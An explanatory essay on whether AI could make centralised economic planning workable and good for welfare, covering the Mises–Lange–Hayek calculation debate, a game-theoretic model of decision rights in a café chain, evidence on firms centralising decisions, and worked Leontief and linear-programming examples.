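# Centralised control of populations through AI, and what it would mean for their welfare

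## What central direction requires and what has limited it

A city can get its food through one office or through thousands of shops. If one office runs the supply, its staff estimate how much bread, milk and fish each district will eat, tell farms and bakeries what to deliver, assign the lorries and decide what each household may have. Shops can supply the city without anyone planning for the whole of it. A grocer who sold out of eggs on Tuesday orders more for Wednesday, a fishmonger with too much cod cuts the price, and a baker hires staff or closes depending on the week's takings.

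The office is a small example of central direction, in which one organisation, the centre, decides what many people do and they carry it out. The centre can be a government, a company's headquarters or the developer of an AI system. The shops are an example of decentralised coordination, in which many people or bodies decide for themselves and adjust to one another through prices, bargaining, votes or shared rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that people plan under both arrangements, and that the dispute is only over who plans. Advanced AI has reopened that dispute because software that can read millions of reports, draft instructions and check that people follow them might let one organisation direct a whole population more closely than any staff of officials could.

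Whether that would be good for the population depends on its effect on their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. Welfare is not the same as output, profit or obedience. The food office can meet every delivery target with bread that nobody likes, and a shop can make a good profit in a district where the poor go hungry. Both systems also face what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their interests differ from yours and you cannot see all they do. The office has this problem with a bakery manager who orders more flour than he needs and sells the rest. Citizens have the same problem with the office, because they want it to work for them and cannot see inside it.

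### The steps, and what has held each one back

Central direction takes six steps, and each has had its own obstacle.

1. Collect knowledge. The centre has to learn what people want, what they can do and what lies in every storeroom, but that knowledge sits in millions of heads, changes daily and loses detail on its way up.
2. Compute a plan. It has to find decisions that fit together, so that flour, ovens, drivers and fuel arrive where the others need them, and the number of interlocking quantities has outrun the means of calculating them in time.
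3. Direct people. Each person needs an instruction to act on, and instructions from a distant office have been too coarse for the cases that come up on the spot.
4. Secure obedience. The principal-agent problem has made this expensive, since watching many people has taken many watchers, who need watching themselves.
5. Serve some objective. Rulers have had aims of their own, and even a benevolent planner has had no agreed way to add up the welfare of different people.
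6. Correct errors. A centre that replaces the market and silences complaint has also removed the measures by which it might have told a bad plan from a good one.

The steps depend on one another. A faster computer does little to improve a plan based on false reports, and even perfectly honest reports won't improve people's welfare much if the central authority has other aims. Claims that AI "solves" central planning therefore deserve scrutiny, because they usually concern only collecting knowledge or computing a plan.

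### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued over these obstacles for a century, mostly in the socialist calculation debate, which was about whether a state that owned all the land, factories and machines could use them sensibly. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that it could not, even if its workers were diligent and its officials well-meaning.

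Mises allowed that a socialist state might keep a limited market in consumer goods. A beer drinker could trade his soft drink ration for a teetotaller's beer, and the authorities could learn from the exchange rates what people wanted more of. His objection concerned capital goods, the machines, raw materials and half-finished products used to make other things. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a history sympathetic to Mises, sets out his argument in steps. Without private ownership of capital goods, there is no market for them, and so no prices that reflect how scarce each one is. Without those prices, nobody can work out which way of producing something wastes least. Platinum might make better railway track than steel, for example, but a builder could only tell that using it would be absurd by comparing the prices of the two metals.

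Mises's own example was also a railway. A state deciding whether to build a new line, and along which route, has to weigh cheaper transport for some against the labour, iron, coal and machinery the line will use up. A private company can put all of these into money and subtract. A planner without prices has only tonnes and hours, which can't be added together, and so has to guess. The planner also can't learn from the guess, because the success of a project is as hard to establish afterwards as beforehand. On this argument, the absence of prices damages error correction as much as planning.

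Two of his concessions matter for any argument about AI. He accepted that an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation, since it could keep repeating what it did before. He also accepted that the branches of a large enterprise can keep separate accounts and learn from them, but only because markets outside the enterprise supply the prices used in those accounts. If he was right, a big retailer's success in planning its own warehouses is weak evidence that a state could plan everything.

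Mises also admitted that calculations in money leave out some things people value. Someone working out whether a waterworks will be profitable can count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil only through lost tourists. Mises thought this did little harm, because people can weigh beauty or health directly against the money. The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who favour planning, made a stronger objection in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993). They granted that prices coordinate production reasonably well, but denied that the most profitable use of resources is the best one. If luxury cars earn more than plain housing, that may show only that the people who want cars have more money. The point is sound, so a comparison of central with decentralised decisions cannot use market results as the measure of welfare.

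In the best-known reply to Mises, *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could find prices for capital goods by trial and error. The board announces a price for every input. Factory managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the mix of inputs that minimises their average cost, and expand production until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board then compares what managers request with what suppliers offer.

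Suppose it prices steel at 100 a tonne, and users ask for 10 million tonnes while the mills offer 8 million. The board raises the price to 110. Some builders turn to timber, some mills find it worth running an older furnace, and the gap narrows. If the board overshoots and steel piles up, it lowers the price again. In symbols, the change in a price p is

Δp = k × (D − S),

where D is the quantity that users request at that price, S is the quantity that suppliers offer and k is a positive number that sets the size of the adjustment. When D equals S the price stops moving. The board never has to learn how a mill works or why a builder wants steel. As the American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled, in a passage that Boettke and colleagues quote, it would only have to watch the stocks in its warehouses, and in the 1930s many economists thought that Lange had won.

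Sympathisers with planning have found some of the gaps in the scheme, though. In a market, scarce steel goes to whoever pays most, but Lange's board has no such rule for allocating it while the price is still wrong. Cottrell and Cockshott worried that shortages would cascade from factory to factory before prices settled. Another gap is the principal-agent problem. A manager whose pay does not depend on low costs has little reason to look for ways to reduce them and some reason to misreport them. In his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's article, the Polish economist Jacek Kochanowicz summarised Hayek's objection that the state would need an army of controllers to check the managers' sums, and would then have to work out what the managers could have done instead.

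Lange later came to think that he had made the problem harder than necessary. In a 1967 essay, he wrote that a computer could now solve the whole system of equations in under a second, and that the market was in effect an old, slow calculating machine. He said that the market lags, swings back and forth, and may never settle, and admitted that his 1936 scheme had assumed that prices would settle. Yet he kept a place for the market, because some economic processes might be too complex for any computer and because socialist countries already used shops to distribute consumer goods. Even if modern algorithms bear out his confidence in computing, planners would still need a source for the numbers in the equations.

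No state ever properly tested Lange's idea. Soviet planners relied on commands and allocations instead. In his foreword to the same edition of Mises, Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote that the state employed 110 million people, gave them more than 90 million work quotas, paid them at 460,000 different rates and fixed 22 million prices. He also repeated a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that, even with computers, the planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the coming year. Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism and his foreword is a polemic, but the figures show roughly how many separate decisions a centre must make to direct everybody.

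Heilbroner changed his mind in 1990 and said that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues report, with some regret, that several scholars have reopened the debate since about 2010, partly because of faster computers. The collapse of the Soviet Union cannot settle the debate, because Soviet planning suffered from missing prices, false reports, weak incentives and tyranny all at once, and a single history cannot show which did the most damage.

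### What a price carries, and what a planner can know

In 1945 Hayek shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. The few people who know of the change bid up its price. A can manufacturer on another continent sees only the higher price, so she uses thinner plate or switches to another material, which leaves more tin for those who need it more. If she switches, the price of the substitute rises and its other users economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without anyone ordering them to, and hardly any of them know why.

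The price gives a can manufacturer the one fact she needs for her decision, which is how hard tin has become to get compared with everything else she might use. She does not need to know what caused the shortage, where it happened or who else wants the tin. Hayek claimed that people move in the right direction on very little information. He did not call the result perfect, and he noted that it gets worse when prices are rigid.

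He argued that a central planner faces two difficulties that the can manufacturer does not. The more familiar one is speed. Conditions change every day, and they may have changed again by the time reports reach a central board and orders come back. Better computers and networks help with this.

The other difficulty is that the board does not receive all the information it needs. Planners work from statistics, which officials compile by grouping together things that differ in place, quality and other particulars. Good decisions often depend on those particulars. Statistics therefore leave out local knowledge, which is what people know about their own circumstances, skills and wants at a given time and place. Hayek's examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, and someone who knows of an idle machine or a colleague whose skill is going to waste. Even a computer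 of unlimited speed could not make up for the lack of this knowledge, because it would not have the relevant facts to work with.

Later writers disagreed about which difficulty was the real one. According to Cottrell and Cockshott's summary, the economist Don Lavoie held that the number of equations did not matter because nobody could set them up. Cottrell and Cockshott replied that limits on communication and data storage were already out of date in 1993. They conceded that an economy also has to discover new products and methods, but saw no reason why only capitalists could do this. In their view, a planned economy could set aside an innovation budget and have two or more agencies distribute it, so that an inventor rejected by one could apply to another.

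Opponents of planning reply that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. No survey would have found the demand, because people wanted the product only once they had seen it. This is a good argument against planning from data about existing wants, but a weaker one against central direction as such, because Morita headed an organisation and overruled it. The market then tested his decision, since buyers were free not to buy the Walkman. Planners could pay for such an experiment from an innovation budget, but they would also need a comparable test by people free to refuse the product.

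Hayek thought the knowledge needed to plan an economy could never all come together in a single mind. But he also argued that the choice between central and decentralised planning depends on whether it is easier to bring dispersed knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. Technology can change the answer. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI might move both knowledge and control to the centre. The other side of Hayek's comparison deserves as much attention, since AI can also give individuals more information.

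### Whether it works, and whom it serves

Nearly all of this debate is about whether central direction can work, in the sense that the centre gets the results it wants. Whether it would serve the people under it is a separate question, though writers on AI and planning often conflate the two. The economists mostly assumed that the planner had good intentions so that they could examine the planner's competence. But a real government's or company's intentions are as uncertain as its competence, and bad intentions become more dangerous as competence improves.

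In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the concentration of power in a central authority would still be a major worry even if an AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets now do, which he considered a very big "if". His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Better data would have helped him take more. Better error correction would not have helped the victims, because a central authority corrects departures from its own objective, and one that measures success by the grain it collects does not treat a starving village as an error.

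One dictatorship does not show that every capable centre would behave this way, but Acemoglu also drew on examples from the United States. He argued that even seemingly benign centralisation does economic and political harm, depending on who is in control. His American examples were technology companies whose hold on data keeps competitors out, and advertising businesses that depend on constant engagement and so feed outrage and extremism. These companies do not give their users orders, so the examples bear more on the concentration of information than on central direction. He asserted the harm in a short essay and did not measure it.

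Acemoglu also questioned whether markets would keep knowledge and decisions dispersed if left to themselves. Even without a central planning board, a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same AI model. Opponents of regulation had relied on Hayek for decades, but Acemoglu, who shared Hayek's preference for decentralisation, concluded that keeping it in the age of AI may take more regulation.

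## Moving local knowledge to the centre

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot because they cannot pass on many of the facts they know. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that reasoning and ask what follows once AI makes it possible to pass those facts on. They model a firm rather than a state, and examine who should hold decision rights, meaning the authority to decide what happens to a resource or what a person does.

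### A headquarters and two cafés

One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café has a physical asset, the shop with its ovens, and an information asset, its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The three parties first agree who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what people nearby like to eat. They divide the money they make using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

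Ownership determines what each party could earn if the bargaining broke down. A manager who owns her ovens can carry on alone, so she can hold out for more, which gives her more reason to study the neighbourhood.

The results depend on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. At λ = 1.5, effort worth £100 with one café is worth £150 with two. The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that £100 that the manager could still earn without headquarters. At α = 0.2, she could earn £20.

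If managers cannot pass on what they know, each café is useless without its own manager, and headquarters cannot combine the two cafés unless both managers take part. Owning the ovens would then give headquarters no extra reason to invest, but it would give each manager one, because the manager would have a business to fall back on. Local ownership therefore yields a larger joint surplus (the total gain of the three parties), however large λ is. This restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of ownership.

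If AI can move the knowledge to headquarters, the comparison changes. Write v for the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. The part of her reward that depends on who owns the ovens is

λv/6 under central ownership, and

v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership.

The sixths and the half are weights from the Shapley formula. Central ownership gives her the larger reward when

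λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything. So when the condition holds, all three parties try harder under central ownership and the joint surplus is higher. With α = 0.2, the condition holds when λ is above 1.6. At λ = 2, the manager's term is about 0.33v under central ownership and 0.27v under local ownership.

A bigger chain also runs into the limits of attention. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, it achieves the coordination gain only for those K. Central ownership then yields more when

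λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

| Cafés (N) | Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If a headquarters can follow only ten of its hundred cafés, joint direction would have to make effort twelve times as valuable to justify central ownership. If it can follow all hundred, a gain of about 20 per cent is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, because models can take in hundreds of pages at once, look up relevant records in huge stores of data, and answer increasingly quickly.

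These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With two cafés and λ = 1.3, central ownership would lead the managers to try less hard and headquarters to try harder, and the total could rise or fall. A multiplier below the threshold therefore does not prove that local ownership is better.

Nobody has measured λ either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume it, and they use the same value for every combination of units, but real multipliers must vary a great deal. Two cafés in different towns may gain little from being run together beyond cheaper flour, whereas two halves of a railway line are hardly any use apart. The case for central ownership depends on how much of an economy resembles the railway, which is an empirical question.

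The steep threshold at K = 10 is also partly due to a simplification. If headquarters has no time to process a manager's café, the formula assigns no value to her working with headquarters, almost as if the café stood idle. A real chain would let her run it herself. If headquarters owns a hundred cafés and lets ninety managers decide for themselves, the loss from central ownership is much smaller than the formula implies, and there is little central direction.

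Joint surplus differs from welfare because it covers only the three parties, leaving out customers and rival cafés, and ignores how the parties divide the gain. If central ownership raised the total from 100 to 110 while the managers' share fell from 60 to 40, the change would count as an improvement. A change that raised the total but made every manager miserable would also count as an improvement, unless the misery was included as a cost of effort.

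### Turning know-how into data

The argument for central ownership also depends on codification, which means turning what people know into data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) that others can copy and move. People have long codified rules and recipes in manuals, but manuals have been poor at capturing tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words.

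Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI extends codification by making old paper records searchable, learning skills from transcripts of expert work and vehicle sensor logs, and finding patterns that no person could have listed, such as those in card fraud. Walmart's analysts can now learn from till data that a certain customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive.

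Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, explain why the tacit part of local knowledge matters so much. Tacit knowledge used to spread mainly through direct experience, so an expert's working hours limited its use. An AI model learns from examples without needing the rule behind them, and a firm can then run as many copies as its computers allow. The know-how is stored in the model's parameters, in a form people cannot read. Headquarters could thus acquire a technician's skill even though neither its managers nor the technician could explain it.

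Many companies are still far from centralising what they know. According to *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a position paper on manufacturing, an organisation's knowledge is scattered across many software systems, documents written for human readers and the tacit expertise of staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect lasting gaps, such as customers with very unusual tastes, decisions that cannot wait for a signal to reach headquarters and back, and rare cases with few examples to learn from, but they think these will cover a shrinking share of the economy. Rare cases might even favour the centre, because a type of fraud that one branch manager sees once in ten years turns up about twice a week in a bank with a thousand branches.

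### Are decisions already moving to headquarters?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples predate modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs Fields Cookies ran a program from headquarters that used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop should mix dough, what it should bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and head-office staff came to decide which items each store would stock and how many of each.

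They also report that the four largest firms' share of all American retailing has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of what Americans spent in shops in 1982, but only about a quarter in 2017.

Mrs Fields is good evidence that software could take decisions away from shop managers long before language models existed. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because they show large firms taking sales from small ones, and a chain of a thousand shops can still let each manager choose the stock. Much of the change also came before today's AI, as single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and jobs fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links concentration to spending on information technology, but they concede that past trends may not predict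 the effects of more powerful AI. They leave the question of whether AI adoption shifts authority inside firms to further research.

The most direct evidence comes from factories. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, by Labro, Lang and Omartian, compared more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, over a period when many took up predictive analytics, or forecasting from company data. Headquarters decided what data to gather, and plants that used more analytics delegated fewer decisions. They also became more efficient, holding less stock and shipping more. They spent less on managers' pay and used more temporary workers. The results held in a version of the analysis based on growing government demand for data, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose because firms that were centralising anyway bought more software. The efficiency gains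 are weak evidence about welfare, because a worker who went from a permanent job to a temporary one may well have been worse off.

Those plants were using the forecasting tools of a decade ago. Evidence about current AI is thinner and more mixed. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports Kim and Koning's (2026) finding that start-ups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that AI spreads through American firms both from the top down and from the bottom up, with some workers using it where the firm has not adopted it. This suggests that AI is not purely a tool of headquarters, but it does not show that workers have more say in decisions, because they can use AI every day without gaining any authority.

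"Flatter" is ambiguous in the same way. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) describes staff who take their questions to AI instead of to their manager. If the firm then removes the manager, his decisions may pass down to the staff or up to headquarters, and the organisation chart looks the same either way. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) suggests better things to measure, such as whether an AI's recommendation goes to a supervisor or front-line workers may act on it themselves. On this account, giving every worker access to expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also gives them the authority to use it.

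### Know-how can leave headquarters too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, Goldfarb objects that the model has knowledge flowing mainly one way, to the centre. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, with the people who understand marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts, stock control and customer analysis that once required the backing of a large company, so she might no longer need the company.

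In the model this amounts to a rise in α. If AI let a café owner earn on her own 80 per cent of the value of her effort, instead of 20 per cent, the two-café threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that headquarters' knowledge can flow outward and make decentralisation newly feasible. They reply that central ownership will still be more attractive where λ is high and α is low. That is true, but it does not answer Goldfarb's objection that AI may stop α from being low.

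He also questions whether coordination needs a common owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, supply payments, logistics and analytics to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. In the model, the gains from joint direction come from a headquarters that owns the assets. If a platform can deliver most of the same gains to independent owners, a high λ becomes a weak argument for central ownership. But the platform's operator may see what every seller sells, so much local knowledge can move to a centre even while the sellers keep making the decisions.

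Goldfarb's optimism depends on AI spreading widely, which he thinks is likely if several developers compete and rules permit open models. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, which had spread faster than computers or the internet did. Ide and Talamàs examine the possible effects of wide access by assuming that every firm can use the same AI. In their model, a system that works on its own and knows as much as today's experts benefits both the least knowledgeable people, who get cheap help with hard problems, and the most knowledgeable.

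However, businesses with equal access to a model can still have unequal access to knowledge. A café owner and a chain of a thousand cafés may rent the same AI, but only the chain can give it sales records from a thousand cafés. The size of that advantage probably differs from trade to trade. Goldfarb does not claim that decentralisation is always better for welfare. Tools that let a shopkeeper do without a franchiser also make cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns easier.

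### Knowledge that arises from choosing

Other critics doubt that central planners could ever collect the information they need. Phelan and Wenzel's *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* (2023) concludes that planners could not replace the market even if there were no limits on the volume, speed and variety of data, because markets do more than pool scattered information. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025), the economist Heng-Fu Zou grants that AI improves planning inside firms and governments, but similarly holds that much economic knowledge arises only when people act for themselves. Minton's *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* sets out the strictest version of this argument, in which even a superhuman AI could not plan an economy because the information it needed would arise only through the exchanges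 that the plan abolished.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, contrasts chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden, with kitchens and shops, where people keep revising what they know as they work. It concludes that AI must be as widely distributed as this knowledge. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is concentrating on models that customers can adapt for themselves (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

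These writers discuss several kinds of knowledge, and AI handles some much better than others. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a farmer who knows that a certain field drains badly in its south-east corner. That is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and a few moisture sensors would detect the problem. Such knowledge keeps changing, so a yearly survey would soon be out of date, but sensors that report every minute could largely keep up.

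Tacit skill is harder to capture, but people have been wrong about which skills cannot be captured. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges this and instead describes a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and way of speaking that something is wrong with his request. On this view, her judgement differs in kind from driving because she interprets people, has her own reputation to lose and belongs to the borrower's community. Whoever designs a dataset also decides what matters, and may leave out details such as a handshake.

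The point about the handshake is a fair criticism of any particular dataset. But a bank could test whether AI can match the manager's judgement by having a model and the manager assess the same applicants, lending to some whom only one of them would accept, and counting the defaults. If the model did as well as the manager, its lack of her years in the community would hardly matter to the bank.

Recording changes how people behave, and better sensors do not prevent this. A borrower who learns that headquarters scores posture will practise it. Zou lists this kind of gaming among the problems of comprehensive planning, along with the difficulty of getting people to report truthfully.

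A housing office could also use AI to interview every family in a city, in the family's own language, and follow up on vague answers. This would recover much of what official statistics leave out. But if the answers decide who gets the larger flats, families will exaggerate their needs. The office gets better information if a family has to choose between an extra bedroom and £200 a month for other things, because taking the bedroom means giving up the money. These choices can be compared only between families with similar incomes, since a poor family may take the money even if it badly needs the room.

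Simulation would let the centre predict what people would do instead of asking them or letting them choose. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises a sceptical paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His main example is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of detailed data to predict outcomes for families with unmarried parents. The models did only slightly better than chance. Today's models are much stronger, but Sunstein's objection is that the data are incomplete. Lives depend on chance meetings, other people's reactions and countless events that nobody records, and a better model cannot supply that missing information. He allows that AI might still give accurate odds. Odds are enough to plan the number of maternity beds in a city, but they are a poor basis for telling a particular person which trade to learn.

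There are also opportunities that nobody has noticed. In an essay, the Cosmos Institute retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container. She already had marbles in her kitchen. The institute takes this as evidence that alertness is different from information and hard to program. The example is weak, since an AI system that knew about the child and the marbles might easily have suggested using them.

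A better example is a person who finds out what she wants by trying it. Suppose a trainee nurse discovers in her first month on a ward that she cannot bear the work. Before then, no sensor, interview or simulation could have revealed this, because she did not know it herself. At best, a model could have estimated the odds. So the centre may start out no worse informed than she is. But once she knows, she can leave if she chose the job herself, whereas if the centre assigned her to it, she has to persuade the centre that she is unhappy. The centre could let people try jobs and leave them, but it would then be giving up some of its control in order to learn what they want.

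For machines and raw materials, the argument is about investors. *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lambert and Fegley, 2023) applies Mises's argument about prices to big data and AI. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) adds that a state which abolishes the market also abolishes entrepreneurs, and that no AI can recreate them. That claim seems too strong if only initiative would be missing, since rival teams of people or AI systems could compete for the innovation budget that Cottrell and Cockshott proposed.

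A central planner would find it harder to reproduce the effect of private losses. An investor who puts her own savings into a factory shows how much she believes in it, and if she is wrong, the money runs out and the factory closes. A planning board that spends public money has to close failing projects itself, often against the wishes of the officials who approved them. AI can detect that a project is failing but cannot make the board close it.

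The argument from choice still holds, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Sensors and trained models can collect much of the knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay local. But a central authority can reliably learn what people would give up for something, and whether they like it once they have it, only by letting them make choices that require them to give something up, and letting them change their minds.

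### Who does the learning afterwards

A headquarters that has copied its managers' know-how still needs someone to keep learning, because tastes, suppliers and machines change. In the Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model, when λ exceeds 1 + 3α, managers have more reason to learn under central ownership, since coordination makes their learning more valuable and they bargain for part of the gain. Yet Brynjolfsson and Hitzig end by warning that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. Both can be true only if managers eventually stop contributing anything that headquarters needs. The model omits that case, which matters most if AI can do the managers' work.

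Some firms may hold back for this reason. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites theoretical work in which an employer doesn't delegate a decision to a more accurate AI, because employees who no longer made the decision would stop working on their judgement. Thinking Machines describes how Toyota put expert craftsmen back on its automated production lines in 2014 so that craftsmanship and knowledge would grow. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that people need knowledge and skill to teach the machine.

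The learning could also continue among fewer people. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) traced productivity gains from AI investment to lasting, firm-specific knowledge that companies build up by doing the work, and found that jobs requiring AI skills drove the gains. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), a conceptual paper with no measurements of its own, describes how a firm that keeps centralising could end up with a small group of specialists developing the systems, while most employees train mainly to carry out the resulting decisions and lose much of their say over their own work.

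## Computing a plan for a whole economy

Even if the centre has accurate figures for every factory and storeroom, it still has to turn them into a plan whose parts fit together. If households want more steel pans, the steelworks need more coal, the mines need more steel for their machinery, and making that steel takes still more coal.

### Adding up what a plan needs

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief found a way to follow these chains to their end. The planner writes down how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every good. These numbers form a table, A. If x lists the total output of each industry and d lists final demand, meaning what households and other end users want, then

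x = Ax + d.

The term Ax is what the industries use up in supplying one another.

Take an economy that produces only coal and steel. Making a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of coal and 0.4 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel takes 0.3 tonnes of coal and 0.1 tonnes of steel. End users want 10 tonnes of coal and 20 tonnes of steel. In Leontief's notation, A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and d = (10, 20), so

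coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 10

steel = 0.4 × coal + 0.1 × steel + 20.

The solution is 25 tonnes of coal and 33.3 tonnes of steel. The two industries use 15 tonnes of the coal and 13.3 tonnes of the steel, which leaves exactly what the end users want.

A planner can reach the same answer by repeatedly adding the inputs that production requires. Producing 10 tonnes of coal and 20 of steel takes 8 tonnes of coal and 6 of steel, so the planner raises the targets to 18 and 26. Meeting those targets takes more inputs, which raises them to 21.4 and 29.8, and then to 23.2 and 31.5. Each round roughly halves the remaining gap to the answer.

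Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, computed a plan for an economy with iron, coal, corn and bread, in which consumers were to get 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. After 20 rounds of calculation, the plan required the mines to dig 34,896 tons of coal, because the ironworks, the bakeries and the mines themselves would burn the rest. They then ran the same program on invented economies of up to a million industries. The largest, with about 60 inputs per product, took 68 seconds on a cheap personal computer from 2004. The program was so fast because most goods play no direct part in making most other goods, so nearly every entry in the table of inputs is zero and the computer can skip it.

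### Choosing between plans

With Leontief's equation, a planner can work out what a list of goods requires, but not which goods to put on the list or which of several methods to use for each. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on that choice, and the technique he developed is now called linear programming. The planner looks for the outputs y that

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ b.

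Here v lists the value the planner puts on a unit of each good, C lists the resources each unit takes, and b lists the resources available. The technique is "linear" because it assumes the ten-thousandth coat takes as much wool and is worth as much as the first.

Imagine a workshop with 100 kilos of wool and 150 hours of labour a week. A coat takes 1 kilo and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kilos and 1 hour. The planner values a coat at 6 points and a blanket at 7. If the workshop makes only coats, it runs out of labour after 50 and scores 300 points. If it makes only blankets, it runs out of wool after 50 and scores 350. The best plan is 40 coats and 30 blankets, which uses all the wool and labour and scores 450.

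With one more kilo of wool, the workshop could average 39.8 coats and 30.6 blankets a week, worth 453 points, which is 3 more than before. A resource's shadow price is the amount that one more unit would add to the best possible total, so the shadow price of a kilo of wool is 3 points. For an hour of labour it is 1 point. If the workshop had wool to spare, another kilo would add nothing and its shadow price would be zero. Shadow prices therefore measure scarcity without anyone buying or selling anything.

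They also let the planner add kilos to hours, which Mises had thought impossible without a market. Suppose an engineer proposes a way to make a blanket with 1.5 kilos of wool and 2 hours of labour. At the shadow prices, the old method's inputs are worth 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 points and the new one's are worth 1.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 6.5, so the planner should adopt the new method.

However, the shadow prices depend on the points the planner chose at the start, so which method is efficient depends on how much the planner values coats and blankets. If a coat were worth 12 points instead of 6, the best plan would still be 40 coats and 30 blankets, but the shadow price of wool would fall to 1.8 and the shadow price of labour would rise to 3.4. The engineer's blanket would then use wool and labour worth 9.5 points, compared with 7 for the old one, and would be a waste.

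Kantorovich avoided this difficulty in one of his books by having the planners fix the proportions of the goods, say four coats to every three blankets, and then maximise the number of sets. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), pointed out that somebody still has to choose the proportions.

### A thousand years or an hour

Shalizi's main objection was that linear programming for a whole economy would take too long. With n quantities to choose, m limits on resources and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

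(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of goods, n, the work grows as n^3.5. A plan for a thousand times as many goods then takes about 30 billion times as long to compute.

He took from the economist Alec Nove the figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983, and assumed generously that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

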